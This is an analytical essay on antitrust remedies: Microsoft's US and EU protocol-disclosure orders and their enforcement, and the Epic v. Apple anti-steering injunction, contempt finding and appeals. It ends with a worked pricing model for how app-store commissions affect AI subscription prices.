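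The new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, told the two sides to negotiate "seven days a week and around the clock". The federal government and nine states settled in November 2001. Other states refused to settle and sought more, including free licenses, but she gave them almost the same terms as the settlement. In her view, making Microsoft license its technology for free would have been "unduly confiscatory". Both judgments took effect in November 2002.

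### What computer makers gained

The final judgment of the US District Court for the District of Columbia changed what a computer maker could do with a new Windows PC. The maker could:

- install a rival browser or media player and put its icon on the desktop;
- have the rival program start automatically wherever Microsoft's own would have started;
- hide Microsoft's version from the user;
- sell a PC that could also start a different operating system.

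Microsoft could not retaliate against a maker that did any of this. It also had to charge the 20 largest makers by a published price list, which made it harder to punish one of them quietly with a higher price. Windows could not change the maker's choice of icons for the first 14 days, and after that only with the user's permission.

These terms were easy to check, because anyone could turn on a new PC and look at the screen. But they dealt only with access, so a PC maker could remove the icon for Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, without removing the browser itself.

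### Interfaces and protocols

The judgment also required two kinds of disclosure. The first covered programming interfaces, the commands programs use to get services from Windows. Microsoft had to publish those its own middleware used, so that a rival media player could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's did. It published about 290.

Microsoft also had to license the communications protocols that Windows PCs used with Microsoft servers, on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". These protocols are the rules that a PC and a server follow when they exchange messages, for example to open a shared file. Microsoft could withhold details whose disclosure would weaken security features, and it could require licensees of some sensitive protocols to have a real business need and no history of software piracy.

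No court had found that Microsoft had misused its protocols. The government wanted this term because programs were moving from PCs to servers, and a rival's server software might one day threaten Windows as Netscape had. Kollar-Kotelly compared designing a remedy for such a fast-moving industry to "trying to shoe a galloping horse". She admitted that the term went beyond the proven violations, but she feared that the judgment would soon be obsolete without it.

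A technical committee of three software experts checked Microsoft's compliance. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The judge in the Google search case later adapted this model. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its campus. The members could read the company's source code, question its staff and investigate complaints, but they could not testify in court or speak publicly about their work.

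### Writing the manual

Microsoft had never formally documented the protocols before August 2002, when ten of its technical writers produced about 5,000 pages. At first the government worried more about the license terms than about the content of the documentation. By July 2003 only four companies had signed licenses.

The committee then began to test the documents by having its engineers try to write a small program for each protocol. Whenever they got stuck or found an error, they sent Microsoft a report. Microsoft had 7, 17 or 32 days to respond, depending on how serious the problem was. By February 2006 the committee had sent more than 1,000 reports, and Microsoft had resolved only 300 of them.

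That spring Microsoft gave up on fixing the problems one by one and started rewriting much of the documentation. The plaintiffs trusted the executive in charge, Robert Muglia, so much that they had the judgment amended to keep him in the job. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, describe how the project grew:

| | Early figure | Later figure |
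|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff working on it at least part of the time | 10 (July 2003) | 750 (June 2008) |
| Technical committee's staff | 4 (at the outset) | 40 (August 2006) |
| Pages of documentation | 5,000 (August 2002) | More than 25,000 (2008) |
| Licensees | 4 (July 2003) | 47 (February 2008) |

Only 16 of the 47 licensees were making products with the protocols, so Microsoft had about 47 people on the project for each company that used them. None of the 16 had built a general-purpose server product, the kind most likely to threaten Windows.

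Microsoft also kept lowering the price. Licensees originally had to pay a $50,000 deposit toward royalties. The company suspended the royalties in 2006 and put the documents online for free in 2008, so rivals got roughly what the judge had refused to order.

### How good is good enough?

Kollar-Kotelly wanted documentation that was "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable", and in practice the committee decided whether it met that standard. Page and Childers object that no software company holds its own manuals to it. A commercial developer fixes only the problems that customers run into, whereas engineers who set out to test every protocol will always find more errors.

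Page and Childers' best evidence comes from the licensees, whose questions had led to 1,276 reported problems by June 2008. Microsoft had resolved all but 12 of them, and had said that it knew of no company that had failed to use a protocol because of flaws in the documents. Page and Childers conclude that most developers didn't need the protocols, because they could use public internet standards or add their own software to the PC.

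This is persuasive about the companies that signed up, but it leaves out those that considered a license and declined. When the government surveyed them, some said they had no use for the protocols, while others complained about the royalty, the legal restrictions or the lack of source code. Early licensees also had to build products from documents that Microsoft later decided to rewrite. If the first version had been good, more companies might have tried to build products in 2003, when rival server software had a better chance of making a difference.

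The same argument would probably arise if a court ordered an AI company to document its systems for rivals. Someone has to try to build a product from the documents to find out whether they are usable, because a judge can't tell that from the number of pages or staff.

### Why supervision lasted until 2011

The judgment was set to expire in November 2007. Kollar-Kotelly had chosen five years, half the usual term, because the industry changed so quickly. But the documentation, due by February 2003, was still unfinished when the five years ran out.

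The two sides had already agreed in 2006 to extend the protocol term by two years. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended nearly all the other terms to match, at the request of some of the states and over the federal government's objection. She blamed Microsoft for an "inexcusable delay" but did not find that it had broken the judgment deliberately, and she praised its cooperation. She reasoned that the terms were meant to work together, and that the freedom to install rival software would achieve less if it expired before developers had the information they needed to write that software.

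In April 2009 the two sides agreed to extend the judgment again, and it expired on May 12, 2011, almost 13 years after the government sued. By then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the problems with the technical information had been resolved.

### The European order

The European case began with a complaint from Sun Microsystems in December 1998 (EUbusiness, *EU case against Microsoft*, 2008). Sun said Microsoft would not give it the information it needed to make its servers work properly with Windows PCs. This refusal was central to the European case, but the US courts never ruled on it.

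In March 2004 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it two orders. One was to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft released this version in 2005, and computer makers and consumers ignored it.

The other order gave Microsoft 120 days to disclose, on reasonable terms, the protocols for work group servers, which handle files, printing and user accounts for an office. The European Commission said the price must not reflect the "strategic value" that came from Microsoft's market power. Microsoft had about 95% of the market for desktop operating systems, so a server that didn't work well with Windows was almost unsellable. Rivals would therefore have paid a lot for even the most ordinary protocol, and the Commission did not want Microsoft to profit from that dependence.

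It took two more penalties to enforce the order:

| Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | €497 million | The original violations |
| July 2006 | €280.5 million | Incomplete documentation from December 16, 2005, to June 20, 2006 |
| February 2008 | €899 million, later cut to €860 million | Unreasonable prices from June 21, 2006, to October 21, 2007 |

The second penalty works out to €1.5 million per day of delay, and the third to about €1.8 million per day before it was reduced.

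### The price cut of October 2007

On September 17, 2007, an EU court upheld the 2004 decision and the full first fine. Five weeks later, Microsoft accepted new prices and said it would not appeal (Microsoft, 2007). The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2007) gives the old and new rates for the license that included patents. BetaNews' *Microsoft Ends Fight With EU, Daily Fines Stop* quotes Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, on the rate for the technical information alone.

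| What the rival bought | Microsoft's earlier demand | From October 22, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 2.98% of product revenue | One payment of €10,000 |
| Information and patents | 5.95% of product revenue | 0.4% of product revenue for the patents |

A rival selling €10 million of server software a year would previously have owed €298,000 a year for the information alone, but would now owe a single payment of €10,000. With patents included, its bill would have fallen from €595,000 a year to €40,000 a year, plus at most the single €10,000 payment.

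The change from a royalty to a flat fee may have mattered as much as the size of the cut, since a one-off payment usually doesn't affect the prices a licensee charges. The new terms should therefore have allowed rivals to charge less, but the Commission published figures only for license fees, not for what customers paid.

Enforcement is the best explanation for the price cut. Microsoft was facing penalties of up to €3 million a day, had just lost in court, and agreed to the changes the Commission was demanding. The information may also have had little commercial value by then, since Microsoft had already suspended its US royalties. That could explain why it gave up the money, but not why it held out in Europe until after the ruling.

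The Commission had good evidence that the old price was too high. Kramler (2012), a Commission official, reported that 166 of the 173 unpatented technologies in the documents were not innovative, and that Microsoft and its competitors provided comparable technology for free.

Microsoft's main objection was that the Commission had fined it for charging too much without saying what rate would be acceptable. Chilling Competition's *Case T-167/08 Microsoft v European Commission* (2012) reports that the court sided with the Commission. According to SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission*, the two sides had drawn up pricing principles together, and the court thought these were enough for Microsoft to judge its own rates. The objection still has some force, because "reasonable" can cover a wide range of prices. An order that sets the price, or a formula for it, gives a company less room to delay.

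Some critics thought the new price was still too high. FFII, a group that campaigned against software patents, said in *EU tells open source to start paying MS patent tax* (2007) that the 0.4% royalty would effectively exclude open-source competitors. It is hard to pay a share of revenue on a program that anyone may copy for free. Microsoft promised not to enforce its patents against non-commercial open-source projects, but that did not help companies that sold open-source software. Samba, an important open-source project whose software imitates Microsoft's servers, did take a license to the documents.

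Europe also ended up supervising Microsoft differently. The 2004 decision called for a monitoring trustee, but the court struck down that part, as Law Gazette's *Commission* notes. Under the 2007 terms, Microsoft guaranteed that its information was complete and accurate, and a licensee could sue for damages in London if it wasn't. This left much of the checking to licensees, which is close to what Page and Childers recommended for the United States.

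### Did the case protect Google?

Many people believe the litigation made Microsoft less aggressive toward young rivals, especially Google, which was founded the year the US case began. Microsoft controlled both Windows and the most popular browser, so it could have steered people to its own search engine or made Google work badly. According to this theory, it held back because it feared another lawsuit.

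Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft when the government sued, said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that without it people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Google's Android. This gives some support to the claim that the case held Microsoft back, but Gates described distraction rather than caution, and he had a reason to blame the government for a market that Microsoft lost.

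Changes inside the company are better evidence. The judgment required a compliance officer and yearly antitrust briefings for every officer and director. Each of them also had to sign a statement acknowledging that violating the judgment could put them in contempt of court. Microsoft's document archive, *U.S. Antitrust Case*, lists a November 2002 announcement of a board-level body for antitrust compliance. A manager who wanted to shut Google out of Windows would have known that lawyers might ask about it and that the technical committee could read the code. This shows that Microsoft had a system that could have stopped such a plan, but it doesn't show that anyone proposed one.

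The Justice Department claimed in 2011 that the judgment had helped create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices to challenge Windows. It was assessing its own work, though, and such products could have succeeded anyway. Page and Childers identify Apple and web services as the real threats to Windows, and neither depended on the licensed protocols. They also say that the government apparently thought Microsoft had stopped most of the illegal conduct before the remedy was settled. That makes it hard to credit the judgment with ending that conduct, although the lawsuit may have done so.

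The browser market also fits the theory poorly. Internet Explorer remained the leading browser for years after the judgment. In December 2007 the Norwegian company Opera complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was still shutting out rival browsers by tying its own to Windows. According to the law firm Wells Drew, Bert Foer, president of the American Antitrust Institute, called the US remedy "a slap on the wrist" and noted that Windows still ran on about 90% of personal computers.

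Microsoft did not look cautious in Europe either. For three years after the Commission's 2004 decision, it kept charging prices that the Commission considered unreasonable. If fear of regulators had changed the whole company, it would probably have settled that dispute sooner.

The judgment gave Google little direct protection, because its middleware rules covered programs such as browsers and media players and did not mention search engines. If Microsoft held back from acting against Google, it went beyond what the court required, so this may be a case of anticipation. Microsoft also had a business reason to leave Google alone, since users would have been angry if a popular website had stopped working in Internet Explorer. An internal record showing that Microsoft dropped a plan against Google on legal advice would be much stronger evidence of this than Google's later success.

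## Epic v. Apple: a ruling aimed at prices

The judge in *Epic v. Apple* hoped to lower prices for consumers as well as developers, whereas Microsoft's rivals had wanted cheaper technical information. In 2021 she ordered Apple to let developers point iPhone users to other ways of paying for digital goods. Apple then charged developers up to 27% on those purchases, and hardly any developers used the new option. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and banned the charge. An appeals court has since said that Apple may charge something, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear Apple's appeal. It is much less clear whether consumers pay less when developers do.

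### The commission and the 2021 order

When someone buys a digital item in an iPhone app, such as a costume for a character in Epic's game *Fortnite*, Apple usually keeps 30% of the price. Some developers pay 15%, and Apple takes no commission on physical goods. Apple also used to bar developers from putting a button or link in an app to another way of paying.

Epic sued in 2020 and lost most of the case, according to the main rulings, which are reprinted with Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's suit against OpenAI, held in September 2021 that Epic had not proved a violation of federal antitrust law. But she found the ban on links unfair under California law because it kept users from learning about lower prices elsewhere. She also found that the 30% rate had given Apple larger profit margins than competition would have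 allowed.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers left Apple's commission rate unchanged. Her one-page injunction stopped Apple from "prohibiting" developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other ways of paying. She expected competition to bring prices down. A developer with lower costs on its own website could offer a lower price there and use a link to tell customers about it, and Apple might have to cut its commission to keep the sale. She wrote that this approach would not require the court to "micromanage business operations".

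Appeals delayed the injunction until January 17, 2024.

### A discount of three points

Apple dropped its ban on links the day before the injunction took effect. It also introduced a commission of 12% to 27% on anything a customer bought on the developer's website within seven days of following a link. For most large developers the rate was 27%, three percentage points below the usual 30%, but they had to pay for card processing themselves, which cost more than 3%.

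Suppose a developer sells a $10 item and processing a payment costs 5%. (The 5% is invented, because the court blacked out the real figures.)

| How the customer buys | Apple's commission | Payment processing | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the app | $3.00 | Included | $7.00 |
| Through a link, at 27% | $2.70 | $0.50 | $6.80 |
| Through a link, at 15% | $1.50 | $0.50 | $8.00 |
| Through a link, with no commission | $0 | $0.50 | $9.50 |

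With a 27% commission, the developer earns 20 cents less by sending the customer to its website, even before it offers a discount. If there were no commission, it could cut the price to $8 and still keep $7.60.

Apple also made the links unattractive. A "button" could not have a visible shape around it, the wording had to follow one of five templates, and the link could not appear on a page where the customer could buy in the app. Anyone who tapped it saw a full-screen warning. One employee had suggested the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Video and news apps that paid a reduced 15% rate would have to pay 30% on their in-app sales if they added a link.

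By May 2024, 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links. Half of the 34 had never sold anything inside their apps.

### Why the judge found contempt

Epic asked the judge in March 2024 to enforce the injunction. Apple's witnesses told her that the company had based its commission on the consulting firm Analysis Group's study of what Apple's services were worth to developers. She didn't believe them and ordered Apple to hand over its internal documents.

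The documents showed that Apple had compared two plans in May 2023. The first had no commission but restricted the links, and Apple estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. The second had a 27% commission and few restrictions, with an estimated loss of tens of millions. Apple eventually combined the 27% commission with the first plan's restrictions. The dating app company Bumble had already warned Apple that a 3% discount would not cover developers' payment costs. Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had sat through the trial, argued against a commission, but the finance chief wanted one, and Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with the finance chief.

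Apple chose the rate in July 2023, and the Analysis Group study is dated January 2024. Gonzalez Rogers called Apple's reliance on the study "a sham".

On April 30, 2025, the judge held Apple in civil contempt for disobeying the court's order. She barred it from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app and from imposing most of its limits on links to them. She also found that Apple's vice-president of finance had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt proceedings.

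In partial defense of the rate, an Apple executive testified that many customers would buy more than seven days after following a link, which would lower the average commission to about 18%. That might have been true of subscriptions that people renew for months. But the judge found no evidence that Apple had relied on this calculation when it chose 27%, and Apple's staff had predicted that few developers would use links at that rate.

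### The letter and the spirit of an order

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on December 11, 2025. It admitted that the injunction "does not address commissions at all" but held that a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's spirit. The court noted that to "prohibit" something can also mean to "severely hinder" it. It compared Apple to the state of Maryland, which two centuries ago tried to tax a national bank it had no power to ban.

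Apple argues that this is unfair, because nobody should face contempt for something that an order doesn't mention. It says four other federal appeals courts look only at the order's text. Apple also argues that if Epic thought the order was too weak, it could have asked the judge to change it.

The argument is strongest for rates lower than 27%. A company reading the injunction in 2021 could not have known whether the judge would accept 10% or 15%, and she had written that Apple was entitled to charge for its intellectual property. The argument is weaker for 27%, which Apple's own analysis suggested would keep developers from using the links. It is also hard to answer the Ninth Circuit's practical point that, if only the injunction's exact words counted, Apple could replace each forbidden plan with a slightly different one and Epic would have to go back to court every time.

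Gonzalez Rogers could have avoided some of this by writing in 2021 that Apple must not charge so much that links became pointless for developers. But she would then have had to decide when a commission was too high, and she had wanted to stay out of pricing. Because the order did not cover commissions, Apple lifted its ban on links but kept nearly all of the old charge, and she now has to review a price anyway.

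### What Apple may charge now

The Ninth Circuit overturned the permanent ban on commissions. Civil contempt is supposed to make a party comply or compensate the other side, and a company must be able to end the penalty by obeying. A ban that lasts forever, however reasonable Apple's next proposal might be, looked more like a punishment. The court told Gonzalez Rogers to consider a fee on these terms:

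- Apple may recover the costs that are genuinely necessary to coordinate outside purchases.
- It may also receive some payment for intellectual property used directly in those purchases, taking into account that its own payment system already uses most of it.
- It may charge nothing for the security and privacy features it offers for links.
- It may charge nothing at all until the judge approves a fee.

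The appeals court also let Apple stop developers from making their own links larger or more prominent than its payment option.

*Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that in April 2026 Apple was charging nothing on purchases through links and wanted to keep it that way until the Supreme Court responded. Epic opposed a stay of the ruling, arguing that it would postpone relief for consumers and let Apple go on making excessive profits from in-app sales. The Ninth Circuit granted a stay and then reversed itself, and Justice Elena Kagan refused another on May 6.

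The Supreme Court took the case on June 30 but limited its review to one legal question, according to iClarified's *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026). Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports that Apple argued in its September brief that it should not be punished for violating an injunction's "spirit". In its petition, Apple had also argued that the injunction should protect only Epic, not every developer.

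Even if Apple wins its argument about the spirit of the injunction, it may still be in contempt on some points, because the Ninth Circuit found that the invisible buttons and fixed templates violated the injunction's wording. The finding on Apple's commission is more vulnerable to reversal.

In August the Supreme Court paused the fee dispute for about a day, then let the pause expire. Apple proposed a 15% commission that same week, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. MacDailyNews' *U.S. Supreme Court clears path for App Store commission showdown* (2026) says Apple must defend its rates in the lower court.

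Epic complained in November that Apple had withheld more than 99% of the 122,884 documents found in a search for evidence on how it chose its proposed rates. Apple says the withheld documents are not relevant. The judge had found that Apple profited from delay in the contempt proceedings. Apple has less to gain from delay now, because it can't charge for links until she approves a fee.

Thirty-two states, Washington, D.C., Spotify and Microsoft are supporting Epic in Apple's Supreme Court appeal (Levytam, 2026).

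### Did lower commissions reduce prices in Europe?

Epic's argument depends on developers passing on at least some of their savings. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in 2023 that lower costs make lower prices possible, citing Epic's own store, which charged developers 12%. Benjamin Simon, who runs the app maker Down Dog, testified that some customers felt misled when they bought in the app without knowing about other options, which the judge described as cheaper. That is one company's experience, but it shows how a link could help people find a better price.

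Much more data comes from the European Union, where Apple offered developers new terms in March 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, a law on large technology platforms. Developers who chose those terms paid a standard commission of 20% instead of 30%, but those with the most popular apps also had to pay €0.50 for each new yearly installation above one million.

Apple paid for the main study of how prices changed afterward. *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?* (Choi, 2025) compared prices in the three months before and after developers switched to lower commissions. Choi works at Analysis Group, whose earlier study Apple had cited in the American case. The sample covered about 21,000 products and 41 million transactions worth €403 million. Developers saved €20.1 million, but prices fell on only 9% of products.

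| Products | Price fell | No change | Price rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| All products, weighted by number of sales | 6% | 86% | 8% |
| Developers who switched in September 2024 | 7% | 90% | 4% |
| The same developers a year earlier | 4% | 92% | 4% |

Where prices fell, the median cut was 2.5%. Choi used the September 2023 figures to estimate how many prices would have fallen anyway, and concluded that most of the cuts had nothing to do with the lower commission. The test supports this only weakly, because even if 4% of prices would have fallen without the new terms, those terms could still have caused the remaining three percentage points, or more than 40% of the cuts in that group.

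Pixel Envy's *Apple-Funded Study Finds DMA-Motivated Changes Save Developers Over €20 Million* called Analysis Group Apple's "best professional friends" and noted that Apple had sent the study to selected news outlets before publishing it on its own website. Apple's funding is a good reason to check the work carefully, but it does not make the numbers wrong. The judge in the American case also criticized how Apple had used a study, not the accuracy of its estimates.

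The study's design has more serious limits. It has no comparison group of developers who kept the old terms over the same months, so it can't show whether prices would otherwise have risen. It also leaves out prices on the web and in other app stores, where developers would be most likely to offer discounts to attract customers away from Apple. Only some developers switched, and companies usually pass on less of a saving when their rivals don't share it.

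Still, the study is good evidence that a lower commission did not quickly produce widespread price cuts inside the App Store. Choi could follow prices for eight months for the developers who switched in March and April 2024, and only 10% of their products had fallen in price. Apple also halved its commission for many small developers starting in 2021, and Choi says fewer than 5% of their apps had any price cut afterward.

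### Costumes and AI subscriptions

This can happen even if developers aren't unusually greedy. Selling one more *Fortnite* costume costs Epic almost nothing, so the price that brings in the most revenue is also the most profitable, whether Apple takes 30% or nothing. A commission changes the most profitable price mainly when each additional sale costs the developer money.

A subscription to an AI assistant bought inside an iPhone app is also a digital good, but every question the customer asks uses computing power. Take the invented subscription from the copyright example, which has 36 − *p* million subscribers at a monthly price of *p* dollars. If Apple takes a share *t* of the price and each subscriber costs *c* dollars a month to serve, the monthly profit in millions of dollars is

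((1 − *t*) × *p* − *c*) × (36 − *p*),

and the best price is 18 + *c* ÷ (2 × (1 − *t*)).

| Monthly cost per subscriber | Best price at 30% commission | At 15% | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| $4 | $20.86 | $20.35 | $20.00 |
| $12 | $26.57 | $25.06 | $24.00 |

At a cost of $12, removing the commission lowers the price by $2.57, about a third of what Apple had been taking from each subscription. At a cost of $4, the price falls by about a seventh of Apple's commission. The seller keeps the rest, though it would probably have to pass on more if close rivals got the same saving. The table also does not include payment processing, which would use up part of the saving.

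In theory, AI subscribers therefore have more to gain from a lower commission than people who buy game costumes. But they would save nothing if an AI company kept charging the same round price in its app and on its website. The company might use the money to loosen usage limits, train a better model or increase its profit.
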